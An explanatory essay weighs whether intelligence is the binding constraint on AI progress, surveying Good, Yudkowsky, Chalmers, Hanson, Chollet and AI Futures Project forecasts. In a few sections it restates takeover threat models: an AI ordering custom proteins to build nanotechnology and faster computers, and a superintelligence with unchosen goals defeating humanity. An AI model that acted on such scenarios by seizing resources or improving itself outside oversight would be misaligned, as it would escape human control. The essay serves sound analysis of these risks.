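# Is intelligence the binding constraint on AI progress? The "doomer" argument for runaway self-improvement and the objections to it

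## What the claim says and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the work of building better AI systems that years of progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly futurists and a few researchers. It is now part of the argument that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Many economists and technologists doubt it, arguing that AI progress requires chips, data, electricity and time as well as intelligence.

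In 2026 a sceptic on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, wrote that "doomers" believe intelligence is fundamentally what constrains AI models, so self-improvement will let the models get better without end until they reach godlike intelligence and, with it, godlike capability. The "without end" is stronger than what most of them believe. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research organisation Forethought, questions whether anyone in the field expects real AI capability to go to infinity. The more interesting part is the causal claim that a shortage of intelligence is what holds AI back. If that is true, an AI that makes itself more intelligent removes its own obstacle.

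"Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive label. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, on AISafety.info, distinguishes two views that the word lumps together. Some people, including many AI researchers and heads of AI laboratories, think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. Others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think extinction is highly probable. Opponents use the word freely. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong," as the journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Ruby, a writer in the same community as many of the people called doomers, objects in *Some reasons to not say doomer* that the word turns a belief based on evidence into an identity, and that people reason poorly about their identities. Others in that community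 still use it because no better name has caught on.

The position also has no official statement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they can find no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites the camp, only a central figure, Yudkowsky. They have a point, and this is one reason people end up using a critic's summary in place of the claim itself.

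### What "binding constraint" means

The sceptic's summary uses the economic idea of a binding constraint, which is the input whose shortage currently limits output. Adding more of that input raises output, while adding more of the others has little effect. For example, if a bakery has ten ovens and one baker, who can keep one oven busy, a second baker would double the output of bread. An eleventh oven would add nothing because nine are already idle. Once there are ten bakers, the ovens become the binding constraint, and an eleventh baker would have no oven to use. If the owner then buys more ovens, the bakery will eventually run short of flour or customers.

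So whether an input is the binding constraint depends on how much there is of everything else. This leaves a gap in the claim as the sceptic states it. Even if a shortage of intelligence limits AI progress today, ending that shortage would expose another constraint, and we can't infer from the current shortage whether that constraint is a factor of two away or a factor of a million.

AI companies have already met a small version of this. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe it in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Once Claude was writing most of the company's code, human reviewers could not keep up, and review became the new bottleneck. Favaro and Clark connect this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If writing code takes half of a project's time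 and then takes none, the project finishes twice as fast, and further improvements in coding cannot speed it up any more.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge in their essay that the binding constraint on AI progress could turn out to be the pace of chip fabrication or grid expansion "rather than intelligence itself". They think such a stall is unlikely, but it is a possibility that insiders as well as outsiders raise.

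### What goes into AI progress

Today's AI models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. During a training run, computers adjust those settings step by step as the program processes large amounts of data. Progress means that the next model can do more, or can do the same with less computation.

AI progress depends partly on cognitive labour, meaning work done by thinking, whether people or AI systems do it. Anthropic divides this labour into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next). One product of this work is better algorithms, the recipes by which a model learns and runs.

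Besides thinking, AI development requires chips, data and time. Developers use the same chips to test new ideas, carry out big training runs and serve customers. For years, the data was text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and coding, it now also includes attempts that the models generate themselves and a computer can check. A training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Testing an idea at full size is expensive, so researchers try it on a small model first, but what works there may not work in a large one.

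Chan and colleagues divide the resulting advances into hardware and software. Hardware advances mean better chips or more of them. Software advances improve the data, the algorithms, the code and the research process. In practice, hardware advances take longer to put to use. A company can use a better AI system for AI research almost as soon as it exists, but a better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

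In these terms, the claim that intelligence is the binding constraint means that the supply of good cognitive labour limits the pace of AI progress, and that there are chips, data and time to spare. Stated this way, the claim is empirical, and it could be true of some kinds of AI research but not others.

### The vocabulary of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which help more with the next ones. Definitions vary widely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* requires the system to get better at improving itself, not merely to get better. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help.

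Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories see a compounding speed-up in productivity. Both terms appear in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a catalogue, with dates, of how writers since Good have used such language. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic saw "early signs" of AI building itself, but a month later the company wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. The two statements are consistent if the early signs were of the prosaic version. The maximalist version is still a forecast. Axios reported that Clark put the odds above 60% that a model will have handled all the work of training its successor before 2029.

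Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow according to its length. Even a "slow" takeoff can be very quick. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, contrasted a slow takeoff of months or years with a "hard" one of weeks or hours. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to call takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Cunningham also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2008 put the doubling time of the actual world economy at about 15 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented upheaval.

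The opening definition of the intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less, follows Chan and colleagues. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* also includes an endpoint, describing an AI that goes rapidly from a "relatively modest" level to a superhuman one. The definition based on speed alone is safer because it leaves open how capable AI becomes and whether the process ever stops.

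A software intelligence explosion is the special case in which the stock of chips stays fixed and better algorithms, data and code do all the work. At first sight it looks like getting something for nothing. The mechanism is simple enough, though:

1. A company runs AI systems on its chips, and those systems can do AI research.
2. They find an algorithm that gets the same results from half the computation.
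3. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, or fewer and cleverer ones.
4. The enlarged workforce looks for the next such saving.

The argument for runaway self-improvement depends on whether each efficiency gain arrives sooner than the last. The doubled workforce speeds up research, but the easy ideas are gone, which slows it down. Economists use growth equations to compare these two effects.

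### From Good to the AI laboratories

Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking and early computers, made his argument in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

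The dispute is over the step from "could design" to "explosion". Good's passage covers only design. It leaves out building the better machine, powering it, and testing whether the design works. Good may have thought these matters trivial compared with the intellectual problem, or he may not have considered them. Either way, his argument works only if design is the binding constraint, and he does not argue for that in the passage. Yudkowsky (2013) concedes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since come to "question Good's unquestionable".

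People who quote the passage often leave out Good's condition on the last invention, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky and Cunningham both stop just before that clause. Good favored building such a machine, and his abstract begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also predicted that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a good guess for 1965.

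The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. It appears in the glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in the entry for "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and improve itself. Cunningham lists the phrase under a 2007 book chapter by Yudkowsky, but the glossary is earlier. Yudkowsky's default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and soon afterwards has nearly absolute physical power over the world. He was writing about safe design, where it makes sense to plan for the worst case, but he also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

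In 2001, people who used the phrase pictured one program rewriting its own code, but by 2026 they pictured a company in which thousands of AI agents write software, run experiments and help to train the next model in a data centre. The newer picture is easier to believe because parts of it already exist. It also depends on far more things besides intelligence that could run short, whereas the lone program needed little except itself and a computer.

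Prominent researchers now also take the idea seriously. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They judge a software-driven intelligence explosion possible, a much weaker claim than "unquestionably", and base this on preliminary and partly mixed evidence.

### Three questions that need separate answers

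The sceptic's summary runs together claims that can be true or false independently.

Whether progress would accelerate depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky names three outcomes: a "fizzle", where the gains shrink and die away; a "combustion", where growth continues at roughly the steady exponential pace of the world economy; and an explosion. He was more categorical in a 2008 post. According to a summary of it that MinibearRex relays in *Seq Rerun Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (take off suddenly) once it works on itself, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace in between. The prosaic version that Clark describes looks a lot like that middle case. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that people still steer the research, so the process is not yet working on itself.

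Accelerating AI progress could still reach a limit. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until the food runs out, and it is hard to predict the plateau from the early part of the curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues similarly that a model of AI progress that goes to infinity may describe a long period of real growth very well and then fail near some upper limit. The existence of a limit might hardly matter to people living through that period, but it would matter a great deal whether the limit was just above human ability or many orders of magnitude beyond it.

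Whether it would be dangerous depends less on the other two questions than either side tends to assume. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes AI that makes research ten times faster and then never speeds it up again. That is not an explosion, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old human pace, and with it many of the same dangers. Conversely, Yudkowsky, who fits the label "doomer" as well as anyone, writes that a hard takeoff is not necessarily a bad thing and that the outcome depends on the AI's goals. In 1959, six years before his famous passage, Good similarly said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

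## The argument, premise by premise

Good left out most of the steps between a clever machine and an explosion. Later writers have filled in many of them, each in their own way. Put together from their work, the argument has five premises:

1. Ability can rise far above the human level.
2. AI can do the work of AI research.
3. Each gain in ability yields enough further gain to keep the loop going.
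4. No other input stops the loop early.
5. Great intelligence brings great power over the world.

The first four premises together imply an intelligence explosion that leaves AI far more capable than humans, and the fifth gives it consequences outside the data centre. Catastrophe requires a further claim about the AI's goals, which needs a separate argument. The slogan that intelligence is the binding constraint combines premises 3 and 4: more thinking produces more ability, and nothing else runs out first.

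Most of the ways the argument could fail are less reassuring than they sound. If human experts are already close to the best that is possible, AI could not become vastly more intelligent than us, but it could still be cheaper, faster and more numerous, which would upend the labour market. If AI never learns to do AI research, or learns to do all but part of it, progress would still be limited by the pace of human researchers, though machines might surpass us later.

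If the gains shrink from one round to the next, progress surges and then slows to the pace that new chips and new researchers allow. If some other input runs short, that input sets the pace. This offers little comfort unless the shortage comes early, before AI has far surpassed us. And if intelligence doesn't bring power, we get a system that writes excellent plans that nobody carries out.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

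In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a long defence of the premise that the self-improvement loop keeps going. In this loop, an AI uses its thinking to make a faster, larger or better-designed AI, which can then do more thinking. The premise depends on how much more, which Yudkowsky calls the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases other neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. If k is one half, a single neutron leads to an average of half a neutron, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two neutrons including the first. If k is above 1, the chain keeps growing. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

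It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from by-products that took time to decay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each round as well as the size of k. For an AI, rewriting its own code is a short round, and waiting for a new chip factory is a very long one. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour, which compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to rely on better software and rented chips for as long as it can.

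He says he doesn't mean to argue from the analogy, which is wise. The k of a pile depends on how people stack the bricks, but an AI's k could fall as the AI improves, because it will probably find the easy improvements first.

Yudkowsky illustrates the case for a high k with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had a chart that showed the doublings continuing on schedule even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him whether it made sense to extend the trend past the arrival of minds with that much computing power. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, engineers who think twice as fast should need 9 months for the next doubling, then 4.5 for the one after, and computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months.

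He doesn't believe the 36-month figure, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He concludes that a trend measured while human brains stayed the same won't hold once the researchers themselves improve. That is convincing, but the sum leaves out the parts of chip progress that aren't thinking, such as building factories, which wouldn't go twice as fast just because the designers thought twice as fast.

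### Evidence from brains, chess and science

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are good is human evolution. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the one before, he argues, the fossil record should show later steps taking far longer or requiring far larger brains. But natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Nor did it need a brain a hundred times as large, since ours is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

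He makes a subtler argument from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's "algorithms", so that it can do the same work with fewer neurons. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, natural selection would have favoured smaller brains that use less energy. Their brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where people can end up spending more on light when lamps become more efficient.

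He also thinks engineers should be able to increase intelligence more easily than evolution did. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

Yudkowsky raises several objections himself. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as our ancestors came to depend on it, so the steady progress may partly reflect stronger selection. He replies that the returns still can't have fallen far, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread. Another objection is that much of our lead over chimpanzees comes from language and shared knowledge, a threshold that a species crosses only once. He doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every such threshold. Neither side has much solid evidence, and his reply rests on a judgement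 of plausibility that he hasn't backed with measurements.

A bigger problem with using evolution as evidence is that natural selection tested every change to the brain in living animals, over whole lifetimes. The fossil record therefore shows the returns on design combined with an enormous amount of testing. We can't infer from it how far an AI would get if it could think much faster but not test much faster.

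Computer chess supports both sides. Exponentially more computing power raises an unchanged program's rating only linearly, which is the pattern we would expect if self-improvement fizzled out. But people also kept writing better programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky compares it with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. With a gap of 500 points, the stronger player can expect to take about 95% of the points. So better software can greatly improve performance even on less powerful hardware. Chess is an easy case, though, because a programmer can test a new idea overnight by having the program play thousands of games.

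The record of science fits Yudkowsky's argument less well. The number of published papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If far more scientists produce about the same progress, the returns on research look poor. He mostly blames human problems that a single AI spreading onto more chips would not have: bureaucracies misdirect talent, scientists cling to old theories, and nobody can copy Einstein.

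He may be right, but he admits that the sociology of science is not his field, and his explanation is the one that preserves his conclusion. The rival explanation is that discoveries get harder to make, which would also slow an AI down.

### Chalmers on the step from AI to better AI

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more formally in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines above it, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. He qualifies each claim with "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

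Chalmers argues for the last step by induction, using what he calls the proportionality thesis. In the 2012 wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an equal increase "in the intelligence of systems that these systems can design". If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, then by this thesis it can build one 10% more intelligent than the best that people could build, or 21% more intelligent than people. After 25 rounds, the newest machine is almost 11 times as intelligent as the people who started the process, assuming that intelligence can be multiplied.

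If each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the improvements never stop, but the machines never become much more than 20% more intelligent than us. Endless self-improvement therefore doesn't by itself lead to superintelligence. Chalmers lists diminishing returns among the possible obstacles. His version of the argument is useful because it isolates the disputed assumption, the proportionality thesis, but that thesis is an empirical claim and needs evidence from outside the argument.

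### Waiting for the world

Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that thinking is only part of research. Physicists wait for particle accelerators, and astronomers whose minds ran at double speed would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He replies that most laboratories close at night so the researchers can sleep, which would make no sense if equipment were the bottleneck. But this observation applies to laboratories whose staff think at human speed, and researchers who thought a thousand times faster could run out of equipment very quickly.

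He concedes that a fast-thinking AI may spend time waiting for instruments, though he expects the wait to seem short to human observers. He would have people imagine a whole high-speed civilisation in a locked box, rather than the lone spirit they tend to picture. This civilisation would have slow internet access and would extract everything it could from data that people have already gathered.

The premise about power depends on this picture. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular machines and then much faster computers. He wrote that if protein structure prediction proved to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology was liable to follow "very soon thereafter". In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of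 single protein structures, and no such nanotechnology has followed. He could fairly answer that he was imagining a superintelligence, and AlphaFold is a specialised tool used by human biologists. Even so, predicting protein structures turned out to be only one of many steps towards the nanotechnology he described.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies much more on the premise about power than on any growth curve. They describe intelligence as skill at predicting and steering the world. They argue that an AI far better than humanity at both would win a conflict with us, even though we can't say in advance how, much as a novice can be sure of losing to a chess engine without foreseeing its moves. They mean the title literally for any superintelligence built with present methods, because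 they think training gives an AI goals that nobody chose. Self-improvement is one route to such a machine, and ordinary progress at AI companies could be another.

### Hanson's objection

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated this argument with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson counts perhaps four past jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He suggests that after the next jump the doubling time could be a week to a month. But he doubts that a single AI project could improve itself until it had left everyone else behind.

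Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson the view that progress comes from many innovations spread over a whole economy, though he notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed the summary. On this view, no one agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and human-level AI would not change that. An AI would get nearly all its improvements from outside. Anyone who found a good trick would usually earn more by selling it widely than by keeping it secret, so those who had fallen behind would catch up. This is how China, by importing knowledge that others had already developed, could grow at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%.

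Yudkowsky answers with the example of chimpanzees, which never caught up with our ancestors because the genes behind our ancestors' better brains did not spread to them. AI projects might be similarly cut off if they keep their methods secret or if their designs are too different to share parts. If the returns on self-improvement are high enough, a seven-day lead could become a wide technological gap before the runner-up reaches the same stage.

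They also disagree about how much the number of minds matters compared with their quality. Hanson modelled an economy full of software copies of human minds. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the main point, since better minds count for more than additional ones, and no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. He cites a 1999 chess match in which Kasparov beat a "World Team" with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. A footnote adds that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example substantially. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible.

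This disagreement rests on a dispute about method. Hanson distrusts new abstractions that nobody has tested on familiar cases, such as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and would start from past transitions that look similar. Yudkowsky complains that everyone who does this picks a different comparison: Hanson chooses farming and industry, Kurzweil chooses Moore's law, and an online commenter chose failed prophecies of a new world. Both complaints seem partly right, which is a reason to want better data on AI research itself.

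The evidence so far partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that, by one measure, the best Chinese models are only about four months behind the leading American ones, although they suspect the true gap is larger. Hanson would expect small leads. But a few large companies do much of the work at the frontier and keep many of their methods secret, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Yudkowsky expects the leads to widen only once AI does most of the research, so the present gap doesn't refute him. In any case, Hanson's objection is mainly about who would be in front, and the monthly doubling of the world economy that he describes would itself be fast progress.

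### From automated coder to superintelligence

Good's argument began with a machine that surpassed every human at everything. Yudkowsky thinks the argument requires far less, because an AI only has to be good at AI research. At one extreme, natural selection produced human intelligence with no foresight. At the other, he thinks an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel, would start an intelligence explosion if anything could. He guesses that the threshold lies between the two.

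The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to work out when AI might cross it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI, but their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then replaced the story with a simulation in three stages:

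1. AI automates coding. The milestone is the "automated coder", at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
2. AI acquires research taste, which means skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher and makes the others unnecessary.
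3. AI improves itself without human researchers. It passes "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and may go on to superintelligence. The model defines superintelligence as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

The model addresses the objection about chips. Once code takes little effort to produce, the company runs short of computing power for experiments, and further improvements in coding hardly help. Better research taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment. The doublings can therefore keep getting faster on a fixed stock of chips, provided that taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In some simulations it does, and superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months. In others, the acceleration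 dies out until more chips arrive. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, put the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%.

The dates have moved a lot. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028.

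In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making them twice as fast, that the added speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times the original speed. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the original speed. That takes a little over four doublings, so this simple calculation gives a date in the spring of 2028. The update also began counting the time needed to retrain a model after each improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast.

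The most recent forecasts, published on 10 November 2026, give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 and give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

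The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

Such a large error after three months is a reason to doubt the model's next set of dates. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had already criticised the model for having 33 parameters, one of which could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether the length of task an AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and the method added in August depends on it much less. The November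 error was to predict too little progress, which is not the mistake one would expect from forecasters who were just overexcited.

A more basic objection is that the new evidence covers only part of the argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's estimate is about AI speeding up AI research. It doesn't cover the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field, which might have to wait for data from outside AI research. In that case other inputs would be plentiful for machine learning but scarce for much else, and we could have AIs that were superb at AI research but mediocre at, say, running a hospital. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

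### Does anyone claim there is no ceiling?

None of these leading proponents claims that intelligence will grow for ever. Yudkowsky writes that an AI's changes to its own code "will hit a ceiling" at some point, and he expects runaway progress in chips to reach "(high) physical bounds". The third stage of the AI Futures Project model ends with AI levelling off at "the limits of intelligence". Chalmers defines AI++ as AI that is as far beyond a genius as a genius is beyond a mouse, which is an enormous but finite gap.

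They do place the ceiling high. Yudkowsky points out that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He distrusts any claim about what a much smarter mind could not do, even one based on current physics, and he thinks greater speed or better design might deliver "damn near anything in terms of capability". The word "godlike" therefore has some basis, but he leaves open where the ceiling is without denying that it exists. He even worries that an appeal to unknown possibilities is suspect because no evidence could defeat it.

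The argument therefore has two versions. In the strong version, intelligence is the only thing that ever limits AI, so self-improvement never stops and the AI's power grows without bound. In the moderate version, AI takes over AI research, and the returns stay high enough and the other inputs stay available long enough for it to far surpass the best humans. It then has decisive power even if it stops improving. Any permanent limit, even one far above human level, would refute the strong version, but a critic of the moderate version has to show that a limit comes soon. Yudkowsky regards further growth as mostly irrelevant to policy once an AI has molecular nanotechnology, because the outcome would then depend mainly on the AI's goals.

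## Is intelligence a quantity that can keep rising?

The first premise of the argument is that ability can rise far above the human level. The moderate version doesn't need ability to rise forever, only to have a ceiling well above us. Some critics reply that people are already close to the ceiling. Others reply that "above us" has no clear meaning, because the abilities of humans and machines don't fit on one scale. A critic can't easily hold both views, because being close to the ceiling requires such a scale.

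### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine reasoning, argued in a series of posts in March 2026 that intelligence has a nearby ceiling. He thinks intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and he wrote that people instead treat it like height and imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because polishing a nearly round ball makes little difference.

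*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game by watching it, and one needs five rounds to work out the rules while the other needs fifty. The first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. But the rounds have to contain enough information to determine the rules, and if that takes at least four rounds, no mind could do much better than the first person.

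A bound on this ratio is therefore quite plausible, but it is much harder to say how close we are to it. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet on a personal blog, Towell identifies the optimum with Solomonoff induction. This idealised method considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, so we can't compare humans with it directly. Towell nevertheless accepts that people are close to the optimum, and mentions that they score about 85% on a set of puzzles that Chollet designed. That seems too generous, because a high score on puzzles that people invented for people to solve is weak evidence of how close they are to a theoretical limit.

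Chollet could also be right about the ratio but wrong that the remaining improvements are marginal. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the project about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the success rate is about 90%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore more than doubles the chance of finishing the project.

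He concedes that individual people aren't quite at the bound and machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He doesn't think these change much, because people can get most of them from external tools. Towell's best objection is that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and may never notice a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is protein folding, where the final shape depends on thousands of interacting parts.

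Chollet could answer that AlphaFold, which largely solved that problem, is a tool that biologists use. But if every AI counts as a human tool, then by definition AI can never surpass humans. Chess shows the problem with counting this way. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and maintained for years that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of AI sceptics, the human partner had become useless by around 2013.

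### Irreducible error, scarce data and chaos

In a 2025 essay that presents AI as a "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that no amount of intelligence can prevent because the outcome depends partly on chance. They think human performance is already close to that limit in several areas that matter for hopes and fears about AI. They allow for exceptions such as chess, where speed helps a great deal and a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it.

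Forecasting shows how such a limit works. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything that anyone could find out. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 on events like this. One who says 60% will average 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50% will average 0.25. No amount of intelligence can bring the average below 0.21. Small differences in the score can also reflect large differences in skill, since only 0.04 separates the forecaster who knows nothing from the best possible one.

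Scarce data imposes a similar limit. An estimate of how often a bent coin lands heads, based on 100 tosses, will typically be off by about five percentage points. A superintelligence that had only the results of those tosses would do no better than a good statistics student, but it might ask for the coin and measure the bend. Limits of this kind apply to a fixed set of data, and knowing which data to collect is part of intelligence.

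Collecting more data is less useful in a chaotic system, because small measurement errors keep doubling until they swamp the forecast. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would add only about 20 days of warning, the time the errors take to double ten times. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. Better reasoning can't overcome this limit, because the measurements don't contain the missing information.

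Chaos limits long-range prediction far more than it limits acting well with frequent feedback. A pilot can't predict the gusts that will hit the plane an hour from now, but lands safely by correcting for each one as it comes. People also build roofs without knowing when it will rain. A more capable system could still be much better at using feedback to act well, even where chaos limits its predictions.

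We also can't tell from human performance how much of our error is irreducible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that protein structure prediction had been stuck at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. Most of the earlier error was therefore reducible, though somebody looking at the plateau could easily have concluded that it was noise. There are surely other fields where the remaining error is noise, so we have to check each one separately.

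### One line or many

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the idea of a scale that runs from mouse to human to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally reasonable formula would give a very different number.

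The same AI can rank above or below people depending on how we weight its abilities. Suppose people score 100 in both mathematics and understanding cluttered scenes, while an AI scores 300 in mathematics and 50 in scenes. If the two count equally, the AI averages 175, well above the human average of 100. If scenes count for 90%, it averages 75 and falls below us.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman feats with errors few people would make, sometimes in the same field. They argue that this is a problem for the idea of an intelligence explosion, because intelligence can't be plotted as growing exponentially without a single ordering from less to more intelligent.

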